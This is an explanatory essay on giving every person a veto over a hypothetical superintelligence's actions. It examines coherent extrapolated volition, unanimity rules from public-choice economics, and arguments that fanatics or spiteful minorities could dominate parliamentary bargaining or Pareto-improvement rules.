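# Holdouts, Extortion and Malice When Every Person Can Veto a Superintelligence

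## What an individual veto over a superintelligence would be

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would be far better than people at practically every kind of thinking. People probably couldn't stop such a system once it acted against them, so much of the writing about it asks whose wishes it should serve. One answer is that it should defer to everybody. Its designers would build it to find out what people want and act on that, rather than specify a good world themselves. Because people want different things, such a system needs a rule for handling disagreement. The strictest candidate is an individual veto, under which the superintelligence may act only when nobody objects. A veto-holder is anyone whose refusal alone stops an action, and a unanimity rule is one that lets an action go ahead only if no veto-holder refuses.

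The best-known proposal for a deferring superintelligence, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), does not require unanimity, so one ordinary person cannot stop it by refusing. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that a superintelligence do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, had thought longer and had more of the character they wish they had. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is in there. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is box B even though his decision is box A. The system extrapolates people's volitions in this way and acts only where many of them cohere. Yudkowsky's later encyclopedia-style article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that if people agree in not wanting a runaway AI to turn them into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings,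 the system should prevent the first and leave the pizza alone. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%.

### What the veto covers and who holds it

The 2004 paper contains narrower vetoes. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the future the system was about to bring about and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. (In the later article, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no.) The programmers may also call the project off before it starts, but they may not keep correcting the output until they like it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." These are vetoes over the launch. Each is used once, on a whole future, and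 lapses when the system is irrevocably in motion.

A veto over each action would apply after the superintelligence is launched, when a launch veto can no longer be used. Billions of people would hold it and could use it every day. Someone could allow a thousand medical discoveries and refuse only the plan to dam the river beside their house. This protects people much more precisely than a yes or no to everything, but it also gives each of them many more chances to stop something.

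Launch vetoes in particular raise Yudkowsky's question of whether the past should have a veto over the future. He wrote that if an American of 1800 saw the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil at interracial marriage. Any future worth having will contain something that horrifies the people who have to approve it in advance. This is less of a problem with a per-action veto, since people's views can change along with the world they are voting on.

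The effect of a veto also depends on whether it belongs to people as they are or to idealised versions of them. Suppose Fred hates Steve and refuses to let the superintelligence cure Steve's illness. If the real Fred holds the veto, Steve stays ill. But the cure goes ahead if the veto belongs to a Fred who has thought longer, become more like the man he wants to be, and would be ashamed of his hatred. Idealised selves can also block things that everyone alive would approve. Yudkowsky wanted them to have that power so that they could warn people about choices they would come to regret.

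The drawback is that Fred no longer makes the final decision. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred objected. He thought a superintelligence was different because it could extrapolate Fred's volition far more reliably and would lack the politician's evolved taste for meddling. He may be right, but an idealised veto would then protect people only as well as the system models them, and a system that models them badly is one of the things they would want to veto.

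### Why anyone would want one

One reason to want an individual veto is a gap in CEV. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he called this "a real possibility". Christian Rovner, a correspondent, was troubled that nothing in the design prevented this and that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that a programmer who wrote a bill of rights into the system would be imposing a private morality on the species, and that the most anyone could do was appoint a Last Judge with an off switch. An individual veto would close the gap without anyone having to draw up a list of rights, because any person a bloc tried to use the system against could refuse.

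Economists had worked out the same defence much earlier, for taxes. In an 1896 essay, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called it a "blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that does not serve his interests or even runs against them (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) describes his remedy, in which every item of public spending would come before parliament with a plan for who pays, and the package would pass only with unanimous or nearly unanimous consent. Thomas (2023) quotes the argument behind it in *Knut Wicksell*. If the spending creates more value than it costs, the cost can be divided so that every party is better off and can approve. If nobody can find such a division, that is the only possible proof that the spending was not worth it.

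A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off, each in their own judgment. The surplus is the total gain that the parties can divide. Wicksell claims that a unanimity rule lets through Pareto improvements and stops everything else, but it lets them all through only if people agree whenever a proposal suits them. Wicksell evidently did not count on this, since he accepted three-quarters or seven-eighths as a practical substitute for unanimity, according to Wagner in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*. Thomas also lists obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice that worried Wicksell.

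James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this compromise into a theory in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In its sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Let N be the size of the group and K the number who must agree before it acts. Two costs depend on K:

- External costs are what the person expects to lose through decisions that others take against their interests. These fall as K rises, and reach zero at K = N, because nobody consents to their own exploitation.
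- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of bargains that never come off. These rise with K, and shoot up as K approaches N.

The best rule is the K that minimizes the sum of the two costs, and for most public business that K is short of unanimity. Decision costs rise sharply as K nears unanimity because each member gains bargaining power. A group that needs 60 signatures out of 100 can turn to somebody else when one member asks for too much. If it needs all 100, each member has a monopoly on their own consent and can try to get the whole gain in exchange for it. Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost of bargaining might approach infinity in groups of any substantial size.

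They made an exception for decisions that could strip people of basic rights or property. In those cases, a person might rationally insist on near-unanimity and accept no collective action rather than a weaker rule. A superintelligence that can do anything to anyone seems to belong in the exception. But they argue in a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that a community with sharp internal differences has the most to fear from any rule short of near-unanimity and also needs the most effort to reach agreement. Humanity as a whole is about as mixed as a community can be, so it may both need near-unanimity and find it especially hard to reach.

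The 2004 CEV paper partly follows this tradition. "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence," Yudkowsky wrote. Ruling out one narrow slice of the future should take less consensus than steering into one. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying it.

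A few pages later, he partly retracted this. If the starting rules give every objection so much weight, people may never manage to replace them, which would make the programmers' first draft permanent. He therefore made the asymmetry optional, to be kept only if it did not "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules". He said he would accept compromise over rules, but not over the rules for making rules.

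This is almost exactly the reverse of Buchanan and Tullock, who assume unanimity for choosing the constitution and relax it afterward. They reason that people who cannot foresee which side they will be on have little to fight about. They admit that this reasoning fails where permanent coalitions already exist. It would also fail for anyone who knows in advance that they want somebody else to lose. Yudkowsky's worry about lock-in looks stronger when a single refusal can keep a bad first draft in force.

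### Four people who say no

Ten households share a lake full of weeds. Clearing it would be worth 10 to each of nine households, or 90 in all. Vera, from the tenth household, refuses to agree to it.

She may be a sincere objector, a veto-holder who refuses because the action would make her worse off. If she fishes among the weeds and would lose 5, the neighbours can pay her 6 out of their 90, and everyone gains. The unanimity rule exists for this case, since under majority rule she would lose her fishing without compensation.

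Suppose instead that the clean lake is worth 10 to her as well, but she refuses to sign unless she is paid 60. That makes her a strategic holdout, someone who would gain from the action but refuses in order to get a larger share of the surplus. Her neighbours would still come out 30 ahead in total, so they might pay. But each of them can reason the same way, and if all ten households demand 60, the demands total 600, far more than the surplus of 100.

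In another version, Vera never goes near the lake and does not care what happens to it, but she realizes she can stop the work and demands 60 not to. This is extortion, because she threatens to harm others unless they pay and would gain nothing from the harm itself. Unlike a holdout, an extortionist doesn't have to want the project. She can pick any project that other people depend on, so a veto over every action is worth far more to her than a veto over one.

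Finally, she may be a malicious veto-holder, who wants the others to lose out of spite or because she believes they deserve it. Suppose the clean lake would be worth 10 to her and 90 in total to her nine neighbours, but every unit they gain hurts her as much as losing a unit herself. Without a payment, her net gain is 10 − 90 = −80, so she refuses. She becomes willing to sign if they pay her 40, because each unit they pay both benefits her and reduces their gain. If their gains bother her ten times as much, the required payment rises to about 81, and the neighbours keep roughly 1 each. If she wants them worse off than they are today, she will not accept any payment that leaves them with a gain.

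These four refusals look alike from the outside. Whatever Vera's reason for refusing, she does best to say that she fishes there, because that story earns sympathy and compensation. Buchanan and Tullock expected every party to a bargain to hide their true preferences in this way. Paying everyone who refuses rewards the holdout and the extortionist, while overriding everyone who refuses ruins the real angler. The distinction still affects which remedies can work, because people who refuse as a negotiating tactic will stop once it gains them nothing, but people who genuinely want to do harm will not. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky used the word "spoilants" for agents that want to wreck other people's aims "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic".

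### Eight billion chances to refuse

The lake has ten households, but the world has about 8.2 billion people, and at that scale even very rare refusals are enough to prevent unanimity. If each of N people refuses independently with probability p, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − p)^N, which is approximately e^(−pN) for small p. If p is one in a billion, pN is 8.2 and the chance of universal consent is e^(−8.2), or about 0.03%. For an even chance that one action passes, p would have to be about one in 12 billion. Even at that rate, if people vote on each of ten actions separately, the chance that all ten pass is less than one in a thousand.

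That calculation assumes that people refuse independently, but real refusals cluster because people share religions, governments and sources of news. If people refused only in blocs of a thousand, and each bloc had the same one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the average number of refusers would still be 8.2, but the chance that nobody refuses would rise to about 99%. So the 0.03% could be far too low for a proposal that offends only a few close-knit groups.

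The estimate could also be far too hopeful, because p, the probability that a person refuses, depends on what refusing brings in. If saying no earns a payment, ordinary people will start to say it, and p may be nearer to one than to one in a billion. The problem is worse in a large group because, as Buchanan and Tullock noted, each person's consent is still worth the whole gain to the others, but each feels less responsible if the deal collapses. A superintelligence could lower p by redrafting a proposal until it suited nearly everyone, and extrapolation might remove refusals that rest on mistakes of fact. Neither helps much against someone who understands the proposal perfectly and refuses because it is good for other people. Experiments and surveys would be needed to estimate how many such people there are. The arithmetic shows only that the number would have to be extraordinarily small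 for a proposal to pass.

### Doing nothing has victims too

Whether a refusal is the safe outcome that harms nobody, as assumed so far, depends on the baseline, which is what happens if people reach no agreement. Each person's gain or loss is measured against it. If Fred vetoes Steve's cure, Steve dies whichever baseline we use, but he has a complaint against Fred only if the baseline is what the superintelligence would have done without Fred's objection. Fred has then left him to die, whereas compared with a world without the cure, Fred has taken nothing from him.

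The same ambiguity appears in the classic defence of unanimity. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the seventh chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the houses nearby. If the damage is real, they argue, everyone could agree to tax the householders and compensate the factory's owners for the cost of fitting a smoke filter. But the householders pay only because the smoke was there first. If the baseline were clean air, the factory would need every householder's consent before it could emit smoke. Whoever the baseline favours can keep it in place by refusing consent. The political scientist Rae (1975) concluded that nobody can escape vulnerability to the authority of others, and that a universal right of consent is logically unattainable. The factory example shows why, since the householders and the owners cannot both have a veto over what happens to the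 same air.

Wicksell saw a related problem. As Filoso stresses, consent is fair only if people start from a fair position. Reaching one may mean taking something from the rich, which a unanimity rule can never authorise.

The baseline for a superintelligence is even harder to choose because the world would keep changing while people argued. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who halts the project before launch leaves humanity "no worse off than before". But in the same paper he expected that someone careless would eventually build an AI that killed everyone. If he was right, the baseline includes that AI, and a refusal could lead to the loss of every life on Earth. Designers could instead use the world on the day before launch as the baseline, though people would keep dying of old age in the meantime. It is also disputed whether any action could leave 8.2 billion people no worse off than a given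 baseline. Another possible baseline is a lottery that gives each person a small chance of ruling alone, but Yudkowsky came to reject it because it would give so much to malicious people.

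## A parliament in which a few fanatics can demand everything

The lottery baseline that Yudkowsky came to reject is part of parliamentary CEV, a version of his proposal that handles disagreement by bargaining. Each person has a delegate who knows what that person would want after extrapolation. The delegates negotiate and vote on what the superintelligence should do, and they all believe it will draw one vote at random and carry it out. This protects minorities, because even a large majority thinks it might lose and so has a reason to compromise. But it also gives great power to anyone who sincerely wants other people to suffer.

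### A parliament for one person's doubts

In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliament as a way for a single person to decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, might give some income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

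Under ordinary majority rule, the 90 egoists in a parliament of 100 would have no reason to concede anything, so Bostrom added what he called an extra trick. The delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The egoists therefore think they have a 10% chance of losing and will concede something to reduce it. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins. The person gets the benefit of the compromise without ever having to act on an option that won by chance with few votes.

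Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea more fully in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* with the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pork pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want the linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and accept only the lentil curry, and 20 object only to pork. Every vote for the pie adds to its apparent chance of winning, so the 60 delegates who oppose it have a reason to bargain with its supporters to change their votes. The 10 who care about clams have the same reason to bargain with the linguine's supporters. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because nobody strongly objects to it, although it is few delegates' first choice.

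They also thought this would protect Kira from fanaticism, in which a theory she finds very improbable determines her choices because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. In the parliament, a theory can't gain delegates by treating everything as a matter of life and death. That argument works if the other delegates can tolerate the theory winning, but it fails if they would find that catastrophic, because they will then give up a lot to prevent it.

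Yudkowsky borrowed the model for CEV, with people in place of theories. He wanted animal-rights activists to be able to trust CEV without having to seize control of it. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence, so a small group that cared intensely could concentrate its influence on that one issue and win.

### The fanatics' bargain

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be dangerous to give a superintelligence, described the flaw. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so nothing goes wrong by mistake, and that the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build. Newberry and Ord had pointed out that separate votes can produce a cycle. With three equal factions, two-thirds might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to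 A. A single vote avoids the cycle, but everything then depends on that vote.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. A small group of fanatics believes that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise. This is their sincere moral view, and they would hold it even if it gained them nothing.
2. Their delegates expect a random draw, so they think that voting for the maximum punishment gives them a small chance of getting it.
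3. They would happily exchange that small chance for a near certainty of a lesser punishment.
4. The heretics' delegates expect the same draw. They can keep votes for the maximum punishment out of it only by offering the fanatics something that the fanatics like better.
5. If the heretics would rather face a near certainty of the lesser punishment than a small chance of the maximum, their delegates do best to vote for the lesser one. Almost everybody then votes for it, and the superintelligence carries it out.

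Suppose, for illustration, that the fanatics are 1% of the population, and that each heretic values a good future at 1, an empty one at 0, and the maximum punishment at −1,000,000. The draw is then worth 0.99 − 10,000, or about −10,000, so each heretic would do better to accept a certain punishment of −5,000. The difference between that punishment and a good future is only about half a percent of the full scale.

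In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the superintelligence creates 10^15 minds for every heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments each of them for 10^15 subjective years. The heretics' delegates would still agree to this, as long as the superintelligence could think of something much worse.

The heretics are also paying to avoid a danger that does not exist. If the talks broke down and they all voted for the same good future, it would win with 99% of the votes. Their delegates surrender only because Bostrom's trick hides this from them. (Agreeing on one future would matter, though. If the heretics scattered their votes evenly over a few hundred different futures, the fanatics' 82 million votes for a single hell would be the largest bloc.)

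This problem was easy to miss when the delegates stood for moral theories. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg notes that a theory could in principle demand that another theory suffer, and would then dominate Bostrom's parliament too. But it would be very surprising to find such a theory among those that one person takes seriously, whereas in a population of billions, some people are certain to want to hurt others.

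### How much a hostile minority can demand

Yudkowsky's 2023 note gives a simpler case. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with getting nothing. Count heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100. From the draw, each of the other 99% expects

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

If the others give the hostile 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to create hell, they get 0. If they refuse, they can do no better than the draw, which is slightly worse for them at −0.01, so the 1% can take the whole future.

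More generally, let f be the hostile share of the population and h the number of times hell is as bad as heaven is good. The others expect (1 − f) − fh from the draw. This is negative, and total surrender is better, whenever

h > (1 − f)/f.

With f at 1%, the threshold is 99, so Yudkowsky's figure of 100 barely exceeds it. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a simpler example with five people, cake and spanking. If one of the five is a sadist, f is 20% and the threshold is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the other four should give the sadist all the cake when a spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good.

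The same condition can be written as f > 1/(1 + h), which gives the smallest group that can demand everything for a given h.

| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Hostile share needed | People out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 100 | 0.99% | 81 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 820,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 8,200 |
| 8.2 billion | one person | 1 |

A lone fanatic can therefore demand everything only if hell is about 8.2 billion times as bad as heaven is good. That may be impossible, because there may be a limit to how bad anything can be for a person. If the limit is 100 times the value of heaven, one fanatic can demand only about one part in 81 million of the future. But a movement with 100 million members could still demand everything.

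Smaller groups can still demand more than their share, and as Cederborg puts it, the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power they get. Compared with a guaranteed heaven, the draw lowers everyone else's expected value by f(1 + h), so they would give up as much as that to avoid it. People who merely want all the resources for themselves would leave the others with nothing rather than in hell, so their h is 0 and they can demand f, their proportional share. People who want a hell ten times as bad as heaven is good can demand 11 times their share.

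These figures are upper limits, and hostile delegates might get much less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, to predict where a bargain will settle. The solution is the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no deal, each raised to the power of that party's weight. Suppose Yudkowsky's hostile 1% would be as happy with all the resources as with hell, and value smaller amounts in proportion. They would accept anything over 1% of the resources. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the Nash solution gives them 2%, and they would get everything only if hell were at least 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good.

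Neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord settled how the delegates would divide a surplus, so Yudkowsky's 1% might take the whole future or hardly any of it, depending on who could make a final offer. Cederborg's fanatics are harder to satisfy, since they want punishment and have no use for extra galaxies. The least they would accept is the mildest punishment that they prefer to a 1% chance of the worst one.

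### Extortion without a bluff

Extortionists usually threaten to do something they have no wish to do. When Vera demands 60 in return for not blocking the clearing of a lake she doesn't care about, her neighbours can refuse and see whether she actually blocks it. Refusing doesn't work against a fanatic, because the fanatic's delegate would have voted for hell even if nobody had offered it anything. The others end up making concessions to stay safe, as victims of extortion do, but a policy of never giving in to threats would not change how the fanatics vote.

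A person with ordinary wishes could not easily copy this. Suppose the delegate of someone who just wants more land threatens to vote for hell. If the talks fail, the delegate would serve its client better by voting for the land. So the parliament mostly filters out insincere threats, unless delegates can commit in advance to carrying them out, but it rewards sincere malice.

The fanatics' power resembles a veto because it comes from the baseline, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the disagreement point. They note that a party with little to gain from agreement has a strong bargaining position. A malicious veto-holder loses little or nothing by keeping everyone at the baseline, and a fanatic likewise loses little by leaving a vote for hell in the draw.

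A single veto can block the whole surplus, while a single fanatic controls only one ballot in 8.2 billion. But if the baseline is the world as it is today, a veto-holder can only keep people there, whereas a fanatic with a ballot can threaten them with something far worse. Lone haters would therefore prefer a veto, but a large and very cruel group might do better with the draw.

### What readers of the argument objected to

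One reader of the 2023 post called the argument a version of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets your money by claiming a minute chance of an astronomically large harm. If there is a limit to how bad things can be for a person, the lesser and maximum punishments might be almost equally bad, and the heretics would have no reason to accept a near certainty of the lesser one to avoid a small chance of the maximum one. Cederborg agreed that they would refuse in that case. He thought this unlikely, because a heretic could at least understand the lesser punishment, while a superintelligence could design a maximum punishment beyond human comprehension. He added that the fanatics he had in mind were perhaps one in a hundred or one in a thousand, a much larger chance than a mugger offers.

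He also described a bargain that does not require most people to vote for their own punishment. If half the heretics are willing to convert, the fanatics can offer to spare them in exchange for their votes to punish everyone who refuses. The converts' delegates accept because the converts escape the draw entirely, and the tiny group of fanatics gains the support of half the world for punishing the rest.

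Another reader doubted that anybody would still want eternal torture after thinking it through with perfect information. That may be true, but under f(1 + h), milder hostility also earns a bonus. If extrapolation removed every would-be torturer, the most hostile people remaining would get the largest bonus. The same reader suggested that future minds might be capable of as much joy as suffering, in which case h would be 1 and a hostile 1% could demand at most 2%. However, the delegates would represent existing humans, and the reader thought that evolved creatures like us can probably suffer far more than we can enjoy.

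Cederborg also argued that people could not protect themselves by having the superintelligence erase them from the fanatics' memories, because the fanatics believe that every heretic should be punished, including those they have never heard of.

### Without the draw

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

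Cederborg argues that the obvious fix, removing the draw, would bring back the problem the draw was meant to solve. Delegates would then bargain knowing that the most popular option would win. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. They are certain to win, so they have no reason to bargain, and the 49% suffer horribly for a preference the majority barely holds. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little would not risk a civil war over it, but a superintelligence could carry out the persecution for them without risk or sacrifice on their part. With the draw, the majority would back down at once because it would face a 49% chance of losing to the people it meant to hurt.

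The CEV article contains a partial safeguard against a callous majority. Yudkowsky suggests separately extrapolating the people who contributed to the project and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result of everyone's CEV. If they vote no, the system runs again without any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the system shuts down. The second run would presumably exclude the fanatics as well, but it happens only if the contributors object, and they have a veto that the rest of humanity lacks.

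Cederborg attributes both the tyranny of the fanatics and the tyranny of the 51% to ordinary people having no meaningful influence over which wishes about them the superintelligence adopts. An individual veto is one way to give them that influence. A less drastic option is to keep the draw but let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. Another is to ignore hostile wishes about a person unless that person agrees to have them counted.

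## A rule that nobody may be made worse off

The idea of keeping the random draw but allowing only Pareto improvements comes from a researcher known as davidad, who suggested it while defending *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), which goes through 13 problems and explains how a plan called Safeguarded AI would deal with each. (The list is still in use: *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts research agendas by which of its problems they address.)

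The thirteenth problem is moral. Davidad wrote that plans for using very powerful AI should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", partly so that engineers and governments could work together without hiding their goals. The proposal was to gather everyone's wishes and look for the Nash bargaining solution, with a randomly drawn dictator as the disagreement point.

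Cederborg objected in the comments that a tiny number of fanatics would dominate this bargaining, as they would in parliamentary CEV. Davidad replied that the person drawn as dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the system, so the dictator could not choose it.

### A veto that nobody has to cast

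This proposal has two baselines, which are easy to confuse. The world without superintelligence determines which actions the system may consider, while the random draw affects only how people bargain over those actions. Added to Yudkowsky's parliament, the rule would work like this:

1. The superintelligence compares each action it could take with a world that has no superintelligence, judging by each person's extrapolated wishes.
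2. It strikes out any action that even one person would find worse than that world.
3. The delegates bargain and vote on whatever remains, believing that one vote drawn at random will decide.

The second step gives everyone a veto, because one person's loss is enough to remove an action. Nobody has to announce a refusal, since the system works out who would lose. This prevents some abuses of the veto. If Vera demands 60 as a holdout or an extortionist, she gets nothing, because the system can tell that clearing the lake would not make her worse off. As long as the system reads her wishes correctly, only the spiteful Vera or an uncompensated angler can stop the work.

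The rule also removes the advantage that the draw gives cruel people. A hostile winner can do no worse than leave everyone else at the baseline, so a hostile 1% can demand only 1% of the future, however cruel they are. But spiteful people like Vera still have a veto, and Cederborg's next objection was about them.

### Two people who rule out everything

Cederborg replied that there would be no Pareto improvements to choose from. He imagined Gregg and Jeff, who both believe that heretics must suffer but disagree about who the heretics are. Everybody on Earth, including Gregg and Jeff, is a heretic to at least one of them. If an action improves anyone's life, at least one of the two men therefore thinks it helps a heretic and makes the world worse, so he blocks it. If an action makes someone's life worse, that person blocks it. The argument requires both men to be so committed that even a larger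 say over the far future couldn't persuade either of them to tolerate an AI that spares heretics.

In the comments on his January 2025 post, Cederborg gave a version that needs only one fanatic. Bob believes that anything as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no superintelligence than let one that neglects this duty decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who strongly objects to being punished. Any superintelligence will either punish Dave or spare him, so either Dave or Bob will be worse off than if it did not exist.

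Dave also goes unpunished in the world without superintelligence, but Bob minds that less because nobody there has both the power and the duty to punish Dave. In Bob's view, a superintelligence that did nothing would be failing in its duty. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* therefore counts inaction among the things that make somebody worse off, and calls the proposal incoherent because the delegates would never have anything to vote on.

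Cederborg thinks people overlook this because the idea of a Pareto improvement works well enough in economics. An economist who calls a policy good for everyone is ignoring people who want heretics to burn in hell and would be sorry to see them prosper. Ignoring them does no harm in an ordinary policy debate, because they are rarely an obstacle, but the proposed rule would give each of them an absolute veto.

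### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

A commenter on the 2025 post thought that the fanatics could simply be compensated. In the example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake. One button can produce 20 more cakes, and another produces torture. The heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake for himself and torture for the heretics, and he dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he likes one of his own.

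The heretics would veto any torture. If everyone got two cakes, the fanatic would gain 2 and lose 18, so he would veto that. If he instead gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 and loses 9, which leaves him 2 ahead, so all ten people are better off. The commenter admitted that this "isn't especially fair", but it is much better for the heretics than a draw in which the fanatic could win and press the torture button.

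The commenter stopped at this one case. The arithmetic below extends it and comes from neither side of the debate. Suppose the fanatic minds a heretic's cake k times as much as he values his own. If the heretics get X cakes in total, he gets 20 − X, and he accepts as long as

20 − X ≥ kX, which means X ≤ 20/(1 + k).

The heretics can get at most 10 cakes between them at k = 1, and at most a fifth of one cake at k = 99. The amount never reaches zero, so a single fanatic of this kind can greatly reduce what the heretics get from an agreement but can't prevent one.

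On average, the random draw divides the cakes the same way as the commenter's split. If a heretic wins at k = 1, she can take at most 10 cakes, because the other 10 must go to the fanatic so that he is not made worse off. If the fanatic wins, he takes all 20. Each heretic has a one-in-ten chance of 10 cakes, so she expects one. The fanatic expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.

Adding more fanatics can make agreement impossible. Suppose there are m of them, and each minds everybody else's new cakes, including those that go to the other fanatics. Let C be the number of cakes that the fanatics get in total. Each fanatic's own cakes must be at least k times everyone else's. Adding up these m conditions gives

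C ≥ k[mX + (m − 1)C], or C[1 − k(m − 1)] ≥ kmX.

If the heretics get anything, the right-hand side is positive, so k(m − 1) must be below 1. The heretics can then get at most 20[1 − k(m − 1)]/(1 + k).

| How much a fanatic minds someone else's cake, compared with valuing his own (k) | Most the heretics can get with 1 fanatic | With 2 fanatics | With 10 fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
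| 0.5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Compensating one fanatic offends the others, and compensating them offends the first again. These rounds of compensation shrink and eventually settle only if k(m − 1) < 1, where m is the number of fanatics and k is how much each minds another's gain relative to how much he values his own. Otherwise no amount of cake is enough, because the condition doesn't depend on how much cake there is. The commenter later suggested that a superintelligence with "septillions of reachable stars" to share out should be able to find many Pareto improvements. That is plausible with one fanatic, but with 1,001 it would require each to mind another's gain less than a thousandth as much as he valued his own.

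One of the two important assumptions here is that the fanatics resent each other. Gregg and Jeff are so destructive because their religions condemn each other. If the fanatics all belong to the same religion and resent only the heretics, the heretics can get up to 20/(1 + km), which shrinks as the movement grows but never reaches zero.

The other assumption is that a fanatic minds the total that other people gain, so that a billion small gains offend him as much as one gain a billion times larger. If he minds their average gain, he is much easier to satisfy. Suppose 1% of people mind everyone else's average gain as much as they value their own. Each of them would accept an equal share, which leaves 99% of the surplus for everyone else. They could mind the average almost 100 times as much before agreement became impossible. People who resent their neighbours' good fortune may well mind something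 closer to the average than the total, in which case ordinary envy would rarely use up the surplus.

### Would Bob change his mind?

Cederborg answered the cake example by saying that Bob would turn down any number of cakes. The commenter had pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that many hostile people will accept a benefit that also helps someone they condemn. But this is weak evidence about people who refuse to trade, and none of today's fanatics can block trades between other people. A superintelligence that governs the world is also not much like a shopkeeper whose religion the customer condemns.

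The commenter then tried to state Bob's reasoning as a set of principles, such as that everyone must punish anyone who deserves it, and that no amount of good makes up for a single forbidden act. Bob might reject rules like these if he thought them over. Cederborg said that Bob's view is simpler. Bob thinks one particular failure is enough to make an AI unethical, much as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does afterwards. He is also horrified by the idea of bad people winning the struggle to control the future. Cederborg thought that each part of this view was common. Many people think that a police officer who meets a gunman has a duty to act, that it is wrong to be on good terms with someone wicked, or that it matters who is in charge.

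Only a few people may combine all these attitudes and hold to them at any price, but the rule fails if there is one such person among 8.2 billion and one person he condemns. The commenter put the chance that they would leave no Pareto improvements at 20%, and called that enough to justify more research. There were three reasons for not putting it higher, all with rough credences that the commenter described as neither stable nor precise:

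- There was a 20% chance that such beliefs would not survive extrapolation, perhaps because there is a correct morality to discover or because the beliefs contradict each other.
- There was a 50% chance of finding an improvement that the beliefs did not forbid. The parliament might create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to, or a large number of human-level AIs that improved the world without deciding its fate.
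- There was an 80% chance that a parliament of minds who knew everything and had reflected for an eternity would come up with something ingenious.

If these were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%. So the commenter's 20% makes sense only if they tend to fail together, which might happen if people like Bob are very stubborn.

Cederborg rejected all three. Extrapolation would have to change everyone who held such values. A process that turned Bob into someone who accepted a merciful AI would have rewritten his morality in ways he would find horrific. Bob also might not change his mind if he learned that the correct morality disagreed with him. He could stop using the word "unethical" and object just as strongly to an AI whose values conflicted with his own.

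As for the second reason, making an AI that cannot punish Dave is morally the same as not punishing him, and releasing a large number of human-level AIs is also a way of deciding the fate of the world. The third reason depends on somebody clever looking for a way out, but the rule is part of the definition of what the AI is trying to do, so no AI yet exists that prefers one list of permitted actions to another. If delegates could add to the list by clever reinterpretation, the fanatics' delegates could put torture back on it in the same way.

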